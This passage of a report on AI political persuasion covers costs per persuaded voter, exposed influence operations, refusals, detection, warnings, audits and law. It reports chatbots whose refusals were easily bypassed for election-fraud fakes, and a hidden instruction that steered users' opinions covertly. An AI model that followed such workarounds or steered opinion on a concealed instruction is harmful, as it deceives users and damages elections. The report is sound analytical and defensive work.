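For a chatbot's owner, a weak effect on many people can add up to more than a strong effect on a few. Velez and colleagues tested a hidden instruction that moved opinion by 0.05 points on a five-point scale, or about 1.25 points out of 100. If 30% of an electorate used a chatbot with such an instruction, and it worked as well on them, average opinion would move by almost 0.4 points out of 100. That is about three times the shift from 1% of the electorate having a full persuasive conversation. The 0.4-point estimate is generous because parts of the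 experiment made persuasion easier than usual.

### What a persuaded voter costs

Anyone without a popular chatbot has to pay for reach. The main estimate of the cost comes from *A Framework to Assess the Persuasion Risks* (Chen, Kalla and colleagues, 2025; published in the Journal of Experimental Political Science in 2026). In its first experiment, 5,198 Americans either talked to Claude 3.5 Sonnet about cheaper college tuition for illegal immigrants, watched a three-minute video of a teacher making the case for it, or watched an unrelated video. The chatbot and the teacher each raised support by about 13 percentage points at first, and about 5 points of that remained a month later. Whether the chatbot called itself a human or an AI made no difference.

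A second experiment, with a newer Claude model, real campaign advertisements and three issues, also found no consistent advantage for the chatbot. The researchers then tried to recruit people for conversations outside the experiments, and estimated the cost of each persuaded voter:

cost per persuaded voter = cost of reaching one person / lasting effect on that person

| Method | Cost of reaching one person | Assumed lasting effect, in percentage points | Cost per persuaded voter |
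|---|---|---|---|
| Video advertisement on YouTube | $0.05 | 0.05 | $100 |
| Chatbot, members of a paid survey panel | $2.39 | 5 | $48 |
| Chatbot, Meta advertisements offering $1 to talk | $2.64 | 5 | $53 |
| Chatbot, Meta advertisements offering nothing | $3.68 | 5 | $74 |

Hedrih (2026) reports in *Are AI chatbots a threat to democracy?* that the published version gives a range of $48 to $75 per persuaded voter for the chatbots. A "persuaded voter" here is someone who newly supports the tuition policy a month later. The experiments did not measure votes.

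The chatbots look cheaper mainly because of the third column, where the researchers assumed that a conversation works as well in real life as in the experiment but that an advertisement keeps only 1% of its effect, since viewers outside a survey may ignore it. The 1% figure was the lowest estimate from the 12 academics and campaign professionals they asked. The median was 14%, at which an advertisement would cost about $7 per persuaded voter. If chatbots keep their full effect, advertisements become cheaper than the cheapest chatbot once they keep more than about 2% of theirs.

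The cost per persuaded voter also depends on the price of advertising. The researchers used $50 per thousand views, which campaign professionals had told them was typical in 2024. Based on Google's own data, the price may have been $2.70 to $8.10. At these lower prices, an advertisement would cost only about $5 to $16 per persuaded voter, even if it kept just 1% of its effect.

Coppock, Hill and Vavreck (2020) pooled 59 randomised experiments on political advertising and found small effects whatever the message, sender or audience. Kalla and Broockman (2018) reviewed 49 field experiments on campaign contact, including canvassing, and concluded that the best estimate of its effect on Americans' choice of candidate in general elections was zero. If that is right, even $100 per persuaded voter could be far too low for traditional methods. But whatever makes real voters hard to persuade would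 also affect a chatbot, and the study did not discount the chatbot's effect at all. If a conversation kept 14% of its effect, each persuaded voter would cost roughly $340 to $530.

The effects measured in the experiments should probably be discounted somewhat for people reached through advertisements. The 55 conversations from the unpaid Meta advertisements include any in which a person typed at least one statement, whereas people in the experiments typically wrote four messages. The researchers also read the transcripts and found that people on the survey panel seemed more persuadable, or more willing to engage, than people who came from Meta.

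Newer models have narrowed the gap somewhat. When Chen and colleagues later tested seven models, the chatbots were about one and a half times as persuasive on immigration as a campaign video. If the lasting effect grew in proportion, the cheapest chatbot would cost about $32 per persuaded voter instead of $48. Advertisements would then be cheaper if they kept more than about 3% of their effect. The comparison still depends mostly on how much of their effect advertisements keep, which nobody has measured.

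Traditional methods are also much easier to expand. The survey panel has only about 110,000 active American members, so a campaign that talked to every member would gain about 5,500 supporters. YouTube estimated that a month of unskippable ads would reach 42 million people. Even at 1% of the panel's persuasion rate, the ads would persuade 21,000 people, for about $2.1 million.

Meta has a far larger audience, but few of its users want to talk to a chatbot. Of 8,253 people who saw the advertisement offering $1, 73 (fewer than 1%) wrote at least two statements to the chatbot. If 130 million Americans saw it, about 1.1 million would have such a conversation, which would produce about 57,000 supporters. If the same 130 million watched a video instead, it would produce 65,000 supporters under the study's harshest assumption and 910,000 under the experts' median. A party might also get fewer replies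 than the researchers did, because people tend to respond more readily to a university.

Text messages may be a cheaper way to reach voters, since a voter can reply without leaving the phone's inbox. American campaigns already send billions of texts each election cycle, and *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* cites reports that some campaigns now use AI to hold the conversations. The cost study did not test text messaging.

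### Why most exposed operations found no audience

Covert operators also have to find an audience, and they usually can't advertise under their own names. The table compares several exposed operations by the Breakout Scale category that Anthropic or OpenAI gave each one.

| Operation | What it produced | Category | How it reached people |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kenyan tweets | Political tweets in batches of 50 | One | No sign that it did |
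| LKM's false news sites | At least 8,913 articles | Two | Its own sites and fake accounts |
| Platform aimed at Malaysia | About 1,000 fake accounts | Two | Its own accounts |
| International Burke Institute | Copied articles and social media posts | Three (low end) | Telegram channels, generally with 10,000 to 20,000 followers |
| Radio Lengo Songo | Radio programmes and articles | Four | Daily FM broadcasts and local news outlets |
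| Social Research Center | Honest research, fake leaks and apparently a forged email | Five | The Peruvian and Polish press, and a Polish politician |

The volume of text has little to do with the ranking. LKM published thousands of articles and stayed in Category Two, while the Social Research Center reached Category Five with help from stories about a single email. New websites and accounts start with no followers, and fake accounts that share one another's posts add no real readers. The station in Bangui was already on the air, newspapers in Peru and Poland already had readers, and Russian state media had an audience before their staff began using Claude.

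A more persuasive model may not help an operator much, partly because some content reaches far more people than other content. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* cites research showing that exposure to digital content varies far more than the persuasiveness of each exposure. Of seven tweets that a Rybar-linked user generated with one prompt, the most viewed had more than 2,600 times as many views as the least viewed, whereas the chatbots in the contests were only about one and a half times as persuasive as elite debaters. An operator would therefore gain much more from a popular account than from more persuasive writing.

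An anonymous account can sometimes find a large audience by itself. The videos that falsely accused James Talarico drew more than 850,000 views in a day. But even if each view had come from a different registered voter in Texas, the videos would have reached less than 5% of the state's more than 18 million registered voters. Many viewers were probably neither Texan nor undecided.

The ratings also have limits. Anthropic stopped several of its cases before they had time to grow, and the categories show where a message spread but not how many people saw it. Radio Lengo Songo was rated Category Four, but there is no published figure for its listeners, so there is no value of *r* for the formula.

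### The dispute over how much to worry

Simon, who studies the social effects of AI at Oxford, accepts that chatbots persuade people in experiments but calls this the "easy" part, compared with getting someone's attention or changing a view they already hold. In *Don't Panic (Yet)*, Simon and Altay (2025) argue that the large effects many people predicted for the 2024 elections did not happen, and that traditional sources of influence mattered far more. In a shorter article, *Generative AI and elections*, they call current concerns "overblown in light of the available evidence".

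Tadepalli reaches a similar conclusion by arguing that if every campaign and intelligence agency can use a persuader better than any human, its effects should be visible in the world. Tadepalli finds no evidence of them. This is less surprising given that, as Velez and colleagues note, persuasion experiments have long found larger effects than those seen outside experiments.

The lack of visible effects is good evidence against large ones, but it says little about small ones. To have an 80% chance of detecting a difference δ between two groups, when individual answers have a standard deviation σ, researchers need about this many people in each group:

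*n* ≈ 16σ² / δ²

With a standard deviation of 30 points, detecting the 0.13-point shift from the first example would take about 850,000 people per group, far more than an ordinary opinion poll includes. A shift ten times as large would still take about 8,500 per group. Chatbots could therefore help a campaign win a very close race without anybody being able to show it afterwards.

The 2024 elections are also becoming a poor guide, because they came before the models that beat elite debaters and before more than one in 20 American conversations with Claude on an election day concerned the vote. Olejnik (2026) argues in *Weaponising AI* that AI will reshape campaigning because political actors can shift attitudes simply by producing large volumes of plausible, authoritative-sounding information. The experiments support part of this, since chatbots that make more claims tend to persuade more.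 But a chatbot's claims reach the person talking to it, whereas most of LKM's articles seem to have had few readers. Olejnik's argument is therefore more convincing for chatbots that people already consult than for text that an operator posts in the hope of finding readers.

I think the sceptics are right about current paid and covert campaigns, because reaching people is expensive and better models do little to lower that cost. Their case is weaker for the companies that own popular chatbots. These companies don't need to compete for attention, and more people are asking chatbots political questions, though so far mostly in the last days before a vote.

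These measures may miss some harms. In *AI is persuasive, but that's not the real problem for democracy*, Simon doubts that AI will swing elections soon but warns of a steady loss of trust in institutions. The formula for the average shift tracks one opinion in one direction, and the cost estimates count supporters gained. Neither measures whether voters stop believing genuine videos or decide that most people arguing online are bots. News reports about fakes can have the same effect on voters who never see the fakes, and the reports usually travel further. Exaggerated warnings about AI persuasion could cause some of this harm for the same reason.

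Nobody has yet measured how much of any decline in trust is due to language models. People distrusted politicians and the press long before chatbots existed, and researchers can't randomly assign half a country to live without language models.

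## Detection, refusal and warnings

A covert campaign has to get its text written, get it past the platforms and get people to believe it, and defenders can try to stop it at each step. These defences do little when the company that owns the chatbot is the one steering users' opinions. The main check on that is outsiders who test the chatbot's answers.

### Refusals and banned accounts

The first obstacle to an influence operation is that the model may refuse to help. When a user connected with Chinese law enforcement asked ChatGPT to plan the campaign against Sanae Takaichi, the request was easy to refuse because the user had stated the aim openly. But ChatGPT edited the same user's progress reports, which looked like ordinary office work. Most requests from influence operators look similarly ordinary, such as translations, headlines or 50 tweets about electricity prices. A model that refused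 all such requests would be useless to honest press officers, who ask for the same kinds of things.

Requests that a model answers can still help investigators. OpenAI learned about the wider Chinese programme because the user kept coming back after the refusal.

Companies also ban accounts, but operators often return. OpenAI banned an Iranian operation called STORM-2035 in August 2024. By June 2025 it was again generating short comments in English and Spanish, according to OpenAI's *STORM-2035* (2025). A Russian operation called Stop News also returned after OpenAI exposed it, and used other companies' tools to make videos, according to OpenAI's *Operation "Stop News"* (2025).

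Refusals and bans are limited mainly because operators can switch to another model. Jacob Klein, Anthropic's head of threat intelligence, said the company had seen users move to open-source models when its safeguards or bans caused them too much trouble, according to Axios' *Governments are turning to Claude to automate spying*. Klein was discussing surveillance, but Storm-1516's probable use of Llama suggests that propagandists can do the same.

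An operator who switches may have a somewhat weaker model and more technical work to do. These drawbacks probably matter little to a propaganda campaign, since most exposed campaigns failed because they had few readers rather than because of poor writing. The AI company can no longer see what the operator is doing.

### Election safeguards before the midterms

Several groups tested chatbots' election safeguards in 2026 and found the chatbots much better at rejecting false claims than at refusing to produce fake evidence for those claims.

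In the Brennan Center's tests, the chatbots that disputed old election falsehoods did so even when researchers posed as sympathisers and kept pressing them. They were less reliable on details. Half of the responses contained an inaccuracy or a bad citation, a finding that the Brennan Center's Lawrence Norden discusses in *How AI Is Reshaping Election Information Ahead of the 2026 US Midterms* (Hendrix, 2026). Many of the broken links led to government pages that the Trump administration had taken down.

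NPR's *We tested how AI chatbots would handle foreign propaganda* (2026) reports a similar result. After Russia shelled a historic Ukrainian monastery in June, Kremlin-aligned outlets blamed Ukraine. When NPR asked several chatbots why Ukraine had bombed the monastery, all rejected the premise. NPR checked the answers against NewsGuard's fact-checks, so corrections existed by then, whereas there were none in the first hours after the false accusation against James Talarico.

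The Brennan Center researchers tested whether someone could produce fakes in bulk by asking chatbots for 100 prompts that would generate false evidence of election fraud. Most refused, but Grok wrote all 100, and its output stated that its list of disallowed activities did not include election disinformation. Every image, video or audio tool the researchers then tried produced convincing fakes.

Some tools' refusals were easy to get around. A slower version of ChatGPT would make a fake Homeland Security memo only if it was labeled as fictional, but the fast version removed the label on request. The image generator Runway replaced ballots with ordinary mail in a picture of someone tampering with votes, but Gemini put the ballots back.

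An operator needs only one tool to comply with a request. If five tools each refuse it 80% of the time, independently of one another, all five will refuse about 33% of the time (0.8⁵), so an operator who tries them all will succeed about two times in three.

The researchers repeated their image tests in October. *Major AI Models Are More Willing than Ever* (Ahmed and Doyle, 2026) reports that only one of six companies had made real safety improvements. ChatGPT now answered election fraud prompts with cartoons. Gemini had stopped putting a visible watermark on its images. Meta AI produced a fake executive order on mail voting that it had refused to make in April, though some of the text was garbled. Good safety results from the spring may therefore no longer hold by the election.

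### Looking for coordination

Social media platforms can see how accounts behave, but not the prompts behind a post. Even a perfect detector of machine-written text would not show them who was deceiving people, because many honest people use AI to write, for instance when posting in a second language.

Chatbots are also bad at detecting AI images. When the Brennan Center researchers showed chatbots the fake images, most chatbots failed to recognise them, even images they had made themselves. Some credited the pictures to real photographers. A California law has required AI images to carry digital labels since August, but Ahmed (2026) found in *Chatbots Still Bad at Spotting AI-Generated Images Despite New Law* that most chatbots do not look for them. Norden adds that one company's detection tool may be unable to read another company's label.

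Schroeder and colleagues recommend looking for coordination between accounts. A program records what each account shares and when, then searches for groups whose behaviour is too similar to be a coincidence. This method doesn't require anyone to decide which opinions are true.

OpenAI's investigators found the campaign against Takaichi partly by tracing a hashtag in the user's report to accounts that posted it with the same memes. Many of these accounts were created in late October 2025, and one had earlier insulted a Chinese dissident. According to the user, platforms removed almost 200 of the campaign's accounts within days. If that figure is right, the removals probably hurt the campaign more than ChatGPT's refusal did, although most such accounts never find an audience.

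Language models make this kind of detection harder because they can vary each account's wording and posting times. Schroeder and colleagues expect operators to train their accounts to imitate real grassroots movements. Real movements can also look coordinated, since supporters often share the same slogan within minutes of each other.

Even a very accurate detector will flag many innocent people if fake accounts are rare. Let *π* be the share of accounts that are fake, *s* the share of fake accounts that the detector catches, and *f* the share of real accounts that it wrongly flags. The share of flagged accounts that are really fake is:

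*sπ* / (*sπ* + *f*(1 − *π*))

Suppose a platform has 100 million accounts and 1% are fake. A detector that catches 90% of the fakes and wrongly flags only 1% of real accounts would flag 900,000 fake accounts and 990,000 real ones, so more than half of the flagged accounts would be real. For 95% of the flagged accounts to be fake, the detector could wrongly flag only about one real account in 2,000.

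If a platform bans real people by mistake, it silences citizens and gives operators a grievance to exploit. Human reviewers can catch some of these errors, but reviewing at this scale is expensive. Schroeder and colleagues suggest that platforms instead label suspicious posts and let users choose whether to hide them. They warn that operators could abuse this system too, by falsely reporting their opponents. They also point out that platforms have a financial reason to do little, because fake accounts inflate the activity figures that bring in revenue.

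AI companies see the prompts and platforms see the accounts, so they can make fewer mistakes by sharing leads. A match between a prompt and a post is much stronger evidence than similar behaviour alone. In 2024 OpenAI traced STORM-2035's comments to more than a dozen fake personas on X and one on Instagram. It shared what it knew, and Meta confirmed that the Instagram account had an Iranian connection, according to OpenAI's *Operation "STORM-2035"* (2024).

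The weakened cooperation between the US federal government and the states may be hard to restore because, according to Norden, many election officials no longer trust the federal government enough to accept its help.

### Checking that an account belongs to a person

Platforms could also require users to prove that they are human. Running 1,000 fake accounts would then be harder, since each would need a real person's credentials. Schroeder and colleagues consider stronger identity checks among the most promising ways to make mass manipulation more difficult, but they list several problems. Millions of people online have no identification, biometric checks threaten privacy, and criminals can hijack verified accounts. Dissidents and whistleblowers may need to hide their names to speak safely.

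One compromise is to verify that a user is a person without revealing their name to other users, and to repeat the check periodically in case someone else has taken over the account. Another is to charge a small subscription fee. A fee of $1 a month would cost the platform aimed at Malaysia about $12,000 a year for its roughly 1,000 accounts. That might stop a lone operator but is unlikely to stop a well-funded contractor.

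Verification also does nothing about real people who post for a campaign. The Social Research Center's unwitting local researchers would have passed any check.

### Warning the audience

If a message does reach people, a warning may make them harder to persuade. Orchinik and Rand (2026), in *A light-touch AI literacy intervention helps protect against AI political persuasion*, tested this in two experiments with 3,208 Americans. Participants gave their view on a political topic, had at least three exchanges with a chatbot that usually argued against it, and gave their view again. Some first read a short paragraph warning that people can instruct language models to persuade or manipulate, and that the models may present information selectively.

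In the first experiment, 1,992 people discussed housing with GPT-4.1. The outcome combined four questions about housing with a choice of which of two charities should receive $100. The warning reduced the shift towards the chatbot's side by 1.8 points out of 100. In the second experiment, 1,216 people discussed one of 15 political issues with Grok 4.5. The warning reduced the shift by 3.2 points, though this narrowly missed the usual threshold for statistical significance. Another group received the warning and was also told which side the chatbot would argue. Their shift was 3.5 points smaller than the control group's, so the extra detail made no clear difference.

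Orchinik and Rand combine the experiments and estimate that warnings cut persuasion by 48%, with a 95% interval from 37% to 59%. The warnings clearly had an effect, but the 48% figure is less certain than it looks and may be too high. When they pooled the same results in points instead of percentages, the reduction was 2.1 points, about a quarter of the average shift of 8.4 points in the control groups. That average is itself very uncertain, with an interval from 0.5 to 16.3.

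Some participants may also have changed their minds without admitting it, because someone who has just read about manipulation could feel foolish for giving in.

DiGiuseppe and Robison (2026), in *Perceived Political Bias in LLMs Reduces Persuasive Abilities*, tested a different message on 2,144 Americans. Each participant held at least one belief that most academic economists reject, such as that tax cuts pay for themselves or that rent control is beneficial. Some participants first read that ChatGPT's training data favoured the opposing party. A stronger version of the message added a photograph of OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, with a politician from that party. GPT-4.1 then tried to talk each participant out of the belief in three rounds, under instructions to stay truthful.

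Agreement with the mistaken belief fell by 1.20 points on a scale from 0 to 4 without any message, but by only 0.86 with the stronger message. The share of people who completely reversed their view dropped from 34% to 22%.

The table compares these results with two findings from earlier experiments.

| What people learned | Effect on persuasion |
|---|---|
| The chatbot is an AI, not a human (Chen and colleagues) | No difference |
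| The autocomplete suggestions may be biased (Williams-Ceci and colleagues) | No difference |
| ChatGPT favours the other party, milder version (DiGiuseppe and Robison) | Down 23% |
| ChatGPT favours the other party, stronger version (DiGiuseppe and Robison) | Down 28% |
| People can instruct chatbots to persuade or manipulate (Orchinik and Rand) | Down 46% |

The percentages come from different topics and models, so they don't show which message works best. But the results are mostly compatible. A label that says only that AI produced something gives readers no reason to think the argument is slanted. The messages that worked told people that the chatbot might have a motive or might favour the other side.

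The autocomplete result is harder to explain, because those people did learn about possible bias. They may have had less chance to resist, since someone using autocomplete has nobody to argue with and may take the suggestion for their own thought. In DiGiuseppe and Robison's transcripts, by contrast, people who had read the stronger message wrote more and argued back more, with little sign that they simply stopped listening. If arguing back is what protects people, warnings may also do less for readers of a false news site than for people talking to a chatbot.

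Knowing about the motive doesn't make people immune, either, as the election experiments by Lin and colleagues showed.

### When a warning protects a mistake

The chatbot in DiGiuseppe and Robison's study argued for the view most economists hold, so the message about bias helped people keep mistaken beliefs. A politician could likewise shield supporters from correction by telling them that chatbots favor the other side. Politicians in both American parties already question whether chatbots are neutral.

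A good warning would make people more resistant to misleading arguments without making them reject accurate ones. Orchinik and Rand did not test whether their warning does this, and they say future research should. Their warning had no clear effect on general trust in AI, which fell by 0.8 points out of 100, a change that could easily be due to chance. The stronger message about party bias reduced trust by a small but detectable 0.10 standard deviations and made people less willing to use AI to challenge their opinions again. A general warning therefore seems to do less harm than an accusation of partisanship.

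A covert operator also won't warn its audience, so the warning would have to come from schools, platforms or AI companies. In both experiments, participants saw the warning immediately before a single conversation. People who see the same warning every day for months may stop reading it.

### Auditing a chatbot from outside

An AI company that secretly slants its chatbot has no reason to warn anyone. Outsiders can look for the slant by asking the chatbot the same questions over time and comparing the answers. They have to start collecting answers before they know what slant to look for, because they can't later recover answers to questions that nobody asked at the time.

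In *Large-Scale, Longitudinal Study of Large Language Models*, Cen, Ilyas and colleagues (2025) questioned 12 models almost daily from July to November 2024, during the US presidential campaign. They wrote 573 questions and worded each in 22 ways, for a total of 12,606 versions. If every model got every version, a single round would have produced about 150,000 answers.

Cen and colleagues separated questions whose answers might change with the news from those whose answers should stay the same. If a chatbot starts to answer the second kind differently, the likely cause is a change to the system. They found both gradual drifts and sudden shifts, which were often mild but persisted across questions. Some followed announced updates, while others had no known explanation.

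*Longitudinal Monitoring of LLM Content Moderation of Social Issues* (2025) describes AI Watchman, a system that tracks refusals by LLMs across 421 topics. In *We Need Ongoing Monitoring of AI and Political Information*, Metaxa and Engler (2026) report that AI Watchman recorded GPT-5 refusing more requests about abortion in September 2025, while the Texas legislature was debating a bill on abortion medication. The rate returned to normal a week later. Metaxa and Engler say that such data can't prove why a change happened. The company may have changed a policy, or the timing may be a coincidence. Some models also leave out information without any notice to the user, and these silent refusals are harder to count.

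Chance variation is another difficulty, because a chatbot can answer the same question differently each time. Metaxa and Engler recommend asking each question 15 to 25 times. If *p* is the share of answers that favour one side and *n* is the number of answers, the margin of error is about:

1.96 × √(*p*(1 − *p*) / *n*)

If an audit asks a model one question 20 times and the answers split evenly, the margin of error is 22 percentage points either way, so only a large change on that question would stand out. If it asks 100 similar questions 20 times each, the margin for the whole set would be about 2 points, provided the answers varied independently. Audits are therefore much better at detecting a broad political slant than a change on a single subject.

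An instruction to persuade with restraint could be very hard to detect. The stealth assistant that Velez and colleagues built mentioned basic income in only about 3.4% of conversations, so an auditor who held 20 similar conversations would have only an even chance of seeing a mention. Even then, one sentence about basic income would hardly look suspicious. Because the assistant argued against each user's own view, its arguments could also have cancelled out when averaged across many test accounts.

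Auditors also have to test the product that people use. *Chatbots and the Ballot Box* (de la Fuente, Read and Benzoni, 2026), an audit for the Institute for Strategic Dialogue, collected 2,400 answers about voting in ten US states. The six models rarely endorsed false claims, and none did so more than 4% of the time in English. But the audit tested five of them through the access that companies sell to software developers, which may lack the consumer product's instructions, and that could change the results a great deal. An audit of Grok's business version in 2025, for example, would have missed most of the slant in the public version.

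In the same audit, 29% of answers to plain questions in English were incomplete, outdated or wrong, and the share was higher in Spanish. Because ordinary errors are this common, bad answers about a candidate are weak evidence of deliberate steering unless they consistently favour one side.

Answers can also depend on who is asking. Cen and colleagues found that every model they examined changed its answers somewhat when a question began with a statement such as "I am a Democrat". Auditors can use accounts with different histories to test for this. According to CyberScoop, States United Democracy Center's *AI and Elections* covers tests from 2025 and 2026 that included Google accounts with a history of visiting websites that question election results. Auditors have to repeat their questions for each type of user, and they usually pay the AI company for the answers.

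## Laws and company rules

A company that secretly slants its chatbot towards one side of an election might not be breaking any law. Most rules on AI and politics deal with faked pictures and voices or require labels on AI-generated content. Few deal with written arguments whose sponsor is hidden.

### The European ban on manipulative AI

Article 5(1)(a) of the European Union's AI Act comes closest to banning manipulation itself. It has applied since February 2025, according to the European Commission's overview of the law, *AI Act*. Amendments that took effect in July 2026 kept the ban on manipulation and added one on AI that produces sexual images of people without their consent.

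The *EU Commission guidelines on prohibited AI practices established by the AI Act* divide the article into four conditions, and a case must meet all of them. The guidelines do not bind the courts. To illustrate the conditions, suppose a country is about to hold a referendum on a new tax. A chatbot company secretly takes money from the "no" campaign and instructs its chatbot to argue against the tax whenever users bring up their finances.

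The first condition is that someone has put an AI system on the market, put it into service or used it. The chatbot company has done so.

The system must also use subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques. The hidden instruction probably qualifies, because the Commission describes manipulation as mostly covert and expects lawful persuasion to be open about the system's objectives. Using accurate arguments may not exempt the company, because the Commission draws on consumer law, under which true information can mislead if its presentation distorts people's decisions.

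Next, the technique must have the objective or the effect of materially distorting behaviour, by appreciably impairing people's ability to make an informed decision. The instruction is evidence of the objective. But the Commission wants a substantial impact rather than a minor influence, and the company's lawyers could point to the eight-week experiment by Velez and colleagues, in which a similar instruction barely changed people's opinions.

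The company would most likely escape on the last condition, significant harm. The main harms the Commission lists are physical, psychological, financial and economic, and a voter whom a chatbot persuades to vote "no" does not obviously suffer any of them. A regulator could still try to show significant harm, because the Commission accepts that individual harms may combine with harm to society, gives weight to how many people are affected and whether the damage is reversible, and names elections as a sensitive setting for false AI output. But the Commission also requires the effect on individuals to be significant in each case. It wants regulators to read the bans narrowly because they carry the Act's highest fines, up to €35 million or 7% of a company's worldwide turnover, whichever is higher.

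A chatbot that incited violence against a minority would be a much easier case. The company would not need to have intended the harm, or even the manipulation.

These arguments are largely untested. By early 2026, a year after the bans took effect, no authority had announced any action under them, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *Red Lines under the EU AI Act*.

### What Europeans must be told

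Article 50 of the same Act has required disclosure since 2 August 2026. The European Commission's *Transparency obligations under Article 50 of the AI Act* explains who must disclose what:

- Providers, who develop AI systems, must make sure people know they are talking to an AI, unless it is obvious.
- Providers must also put machine-readable marks on generated text, images, audio and video. Systems already on the market had until 2 December 2026 to comply.
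- Deployers, who use the systems professionally, must visibly label deepfakes, and also AI-written text that informs the public on matters of public interest, such as politics.

Fines can reach €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover.

The duty to tell people that they are talking to an AI covers bots on social networks. The European Commission (2026) adds in its guidelines on Article 50 of the EU AI Act that an AI agent must disclose on whose behalf it acts. A swarm of fake personas that obeyed these rules would no longer be covert, so their practical use is to give authorities a reason to punish the operators they catch.

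The duty to disclose does not apply when a person passes on what the AI wrote. The Kenyan operator who ordered tweets in batches of 50 would not have had to disclose anything under this rule if they posted the tweets by hand. A party whose text messages are signed "Maria, volunteer" must tell voters about the model if the model sends the replies, but not if Maria properly reviews them and sends them herself.

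The labelling duty for text has a wider gap. It does not apply if somebody holds editorial responsibility for publishing the text and either a person has reviewed it or an editor controls it. The reviewer has to examine the substance, not just the spelling. This exemption makes sense for a newspaper whose reporters draft with AI, but a state newsroom that uses a model to rewrite its government's claims could also qualify if an editor approved each article, even if readers did not know who was behind it. A site that published thousands of articles unread could not.

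The EU AI Act exempts some AI outputs from its requirement for machine-readable marks. Stephenson Harwood's *EU AI Act Update*, a law firm's summary, lists AI translations among them. Translation is one of the most common tasks that influence operators give to chatbots.

Several people in the chain behind a campaign have no labelling duty at all:

- A client who commissions an agency, and does not control how it uses AI, is not a deployer. The agency is.
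- Platforms that merely carry the content are not deployers either, though the European Commission encourages them to preserve labels.
- Private individuals are exempt when they act in a purely personal capacity, even if they post deepfakes on social media.

The exemption for individuals seems to have widened during drafting. Conventus Law reported that the draft guidelines would not have exempted someone who shared a deepfake of a local mayor to criticise the mayor's policies. The final version exempts personal deepfakes on social media without that limit. Anyone who regularly earns money from such posts still counts as a professional.

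Operators outside the EU must comply with its labelling rules if they foresee that people there will see their output. The rules legally apply to Storm-1516's French websites, but its operators are unlikely to start labelling their articles.

### Powerful models and paid politics

The AI Act also requires the makers of the most capable general-purpose models to assess and reduce "systemic risks". A voluntary code of practice, published in July 2025, sets out how they can comply. It names harmful manipulation as one of four such risks, alongside weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks and loss of control over AI. The code's definition fits mass persuasion better than Article 5 does, because it covers the distortion of beliefs across large populations and mentions damage to democratic processes. But the code only asks developers to test their models and manage the risk, and doesn't forbid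 campaigns from using the models.

The EU's regulation on political advertising, which has applied since October 2025, covers text as well as video because its application depends on who is paying and for what. Political advertisements must be labelled as such and name their sponsors. According to the European Commission's summary of the limits on targeting, advertisers need a person's explicit consent to use their data, may not profile people by sensitive characteristics such as religion or ethnicity, and must disclose any use of AI in the targeting. A party that paid to promote a chatbot would probably have to follow these rules. In the referendum example, a case based on the secret payment would be more promising than one based on the harm that Article 5 requires, if a court accepted the chatbot's answers as advertising.

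Requiring disclosure of the sponsor addresses the concealment that makes the example manipulative. In the largest experiment, using personal data made messages little more persuasive, so strict limits on targeting may do more to protect people's privacy than to protect their opinions from influence.

### American law and political speech

In February 2024, weeks after the fake Biden calls in New Hampshire, the Federal Communications Commission ruled that AI voices count as "artificial" under a 1991 law on automated calls, so callers generally need the recipient's prior consent to use them. The agency fined Steve Kramer, who had commissioned the fake Biden calls, $6 million. A New Hampshire jury later acquitted him of criminal charges. The ruling covers only voices, so it does not apply to chatbots that try to persuade voters through text.

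More than half of US states have passed laws on election deepfakes. These laws typically ban realistic fake images, audio or video of candidates in the weeks before a vote, or require labels on them. Legislatures can define the offence fairly precisely because a deepfake has an identifiable victim and shows something that did not happen. A persuasive essay published under an invented citizen's name is harder to define as an offence, since it may contain no false statement and depict no one.

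In August 2025 a federal judge struck down two Californian laws against election deepfakes. Christopher Kohls, who had made a parody advertisement with a cloned voice of Kamala Harris, had challenged them. The judge ruled that one law, which punished people for distributing deceptive election content, violated the First Amendment, which protects political speech more strongly than almost any other kind. The other, which required platforms to remove such content, conflicted with a federal law that shields platforms from liability for what users post.

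A ban on persuasive text would be less likely to survive a court challenge. In *McIntyre v. Ohio Elections Commission* (1995), the Supreme Court sided with a woman whom Ohio had fined for handing out unsigned leaflets against a school tax. An American who publishes AI-written arguments under a pen name could claim the same protection for anonymous political speech. The Constitution can protect lies too. The case for regulation is stronger when the speaker is foreign, because federal law bars foreign nationals from spending money to influence American elections. However, prosecutors can seldom reach an operator in Moscow.

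California's 2018 bot law is one of the few American rules aimed at conversation. It forbids misleading people about a bot's artificial identity in order to deceive them and influence their vote. Operators can avoid liability by telling people that they are interacting with a bot. The law would not prohibit a chatbot with a hidden political instruction, because its users already know that it is a machine.

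### China's labels

China's labelling rules, in force since September 2025, apply equally to text and pictures. AI services must add a visible label to generated content that might confuse the public, and a hidden one in the file's data. Unlike the EU, China also requires platforms to look for these labels and to tell users when a post is, or may be, AI-generated. A service can supply content without the visible label if a user asks for it and accepts responsibility, but it must keep a record of the request for at least six months.

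| Rule | Faked images, voices and video | Persuasive text |
|---|---|---|
| EU labelling duty for professional users | Label | Label if it informs the public on matters of public interest, unless someone reviews it and takes editorial responsibility |
| US ruling on robocalls | Consent for AI voices | Not covered |
| US state laws on election deepfakes | Ban or label, typically near a vote | Generally not covered |
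| California's bot law | Covers bots, not fakes as such | The bot must not hide that it is a bot |
| China's labelling rules | Label | Label |

China's system is the most complete of these, but it shows that labeling AI content has little to do with whether persuasion is honest. The labels don't show users which answers the government's censorship rules have changed. They can also help the authorities trace who made a post, which endangers dissidents.

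### What AI companies forbid

Company rules can go further than American law because the First Amendment restricts governments, not private firms. OpenAI's rules cover political campaigning in general, not only deceptive campaigning. In January 2024, it suspended the developer of Dean.Bot, a chatbot that spoke for the presidential candidate Dean Phillips, even though the bot told voters it was an AI. OpenAI's October 2025 policies still prohibited political campaigning and lobbying.

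Anthropic used to have a similar ban. In August 2025 it announced a narrower one that targets deception, disruption of democratic processes, and voter profiling for campaigns. It said the old rule had also blocked legitimate policy research and political writing.

A rule against deception matches the actual wrong more closely than a ban on all campaigning does. It allows a town council candidate to get help with a leaflet, and it would presumably have allowed Dean.Bot. But it is hard to apply, because requests from covert operators look much like honest ones. A ban on all campaigning is easier to apply only when users admit that they are campaigning. Contractors with something to hide will not admit it, so the ban mostly affects honest campaigns.

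### Persuasion in safety frameworks

The leading companies also publish safety frameworks, which list the dangerous abilities they test for before releasing a model and the protections that each level of ability requires. The companies disagree about whether these frameworks should cover persuasion.

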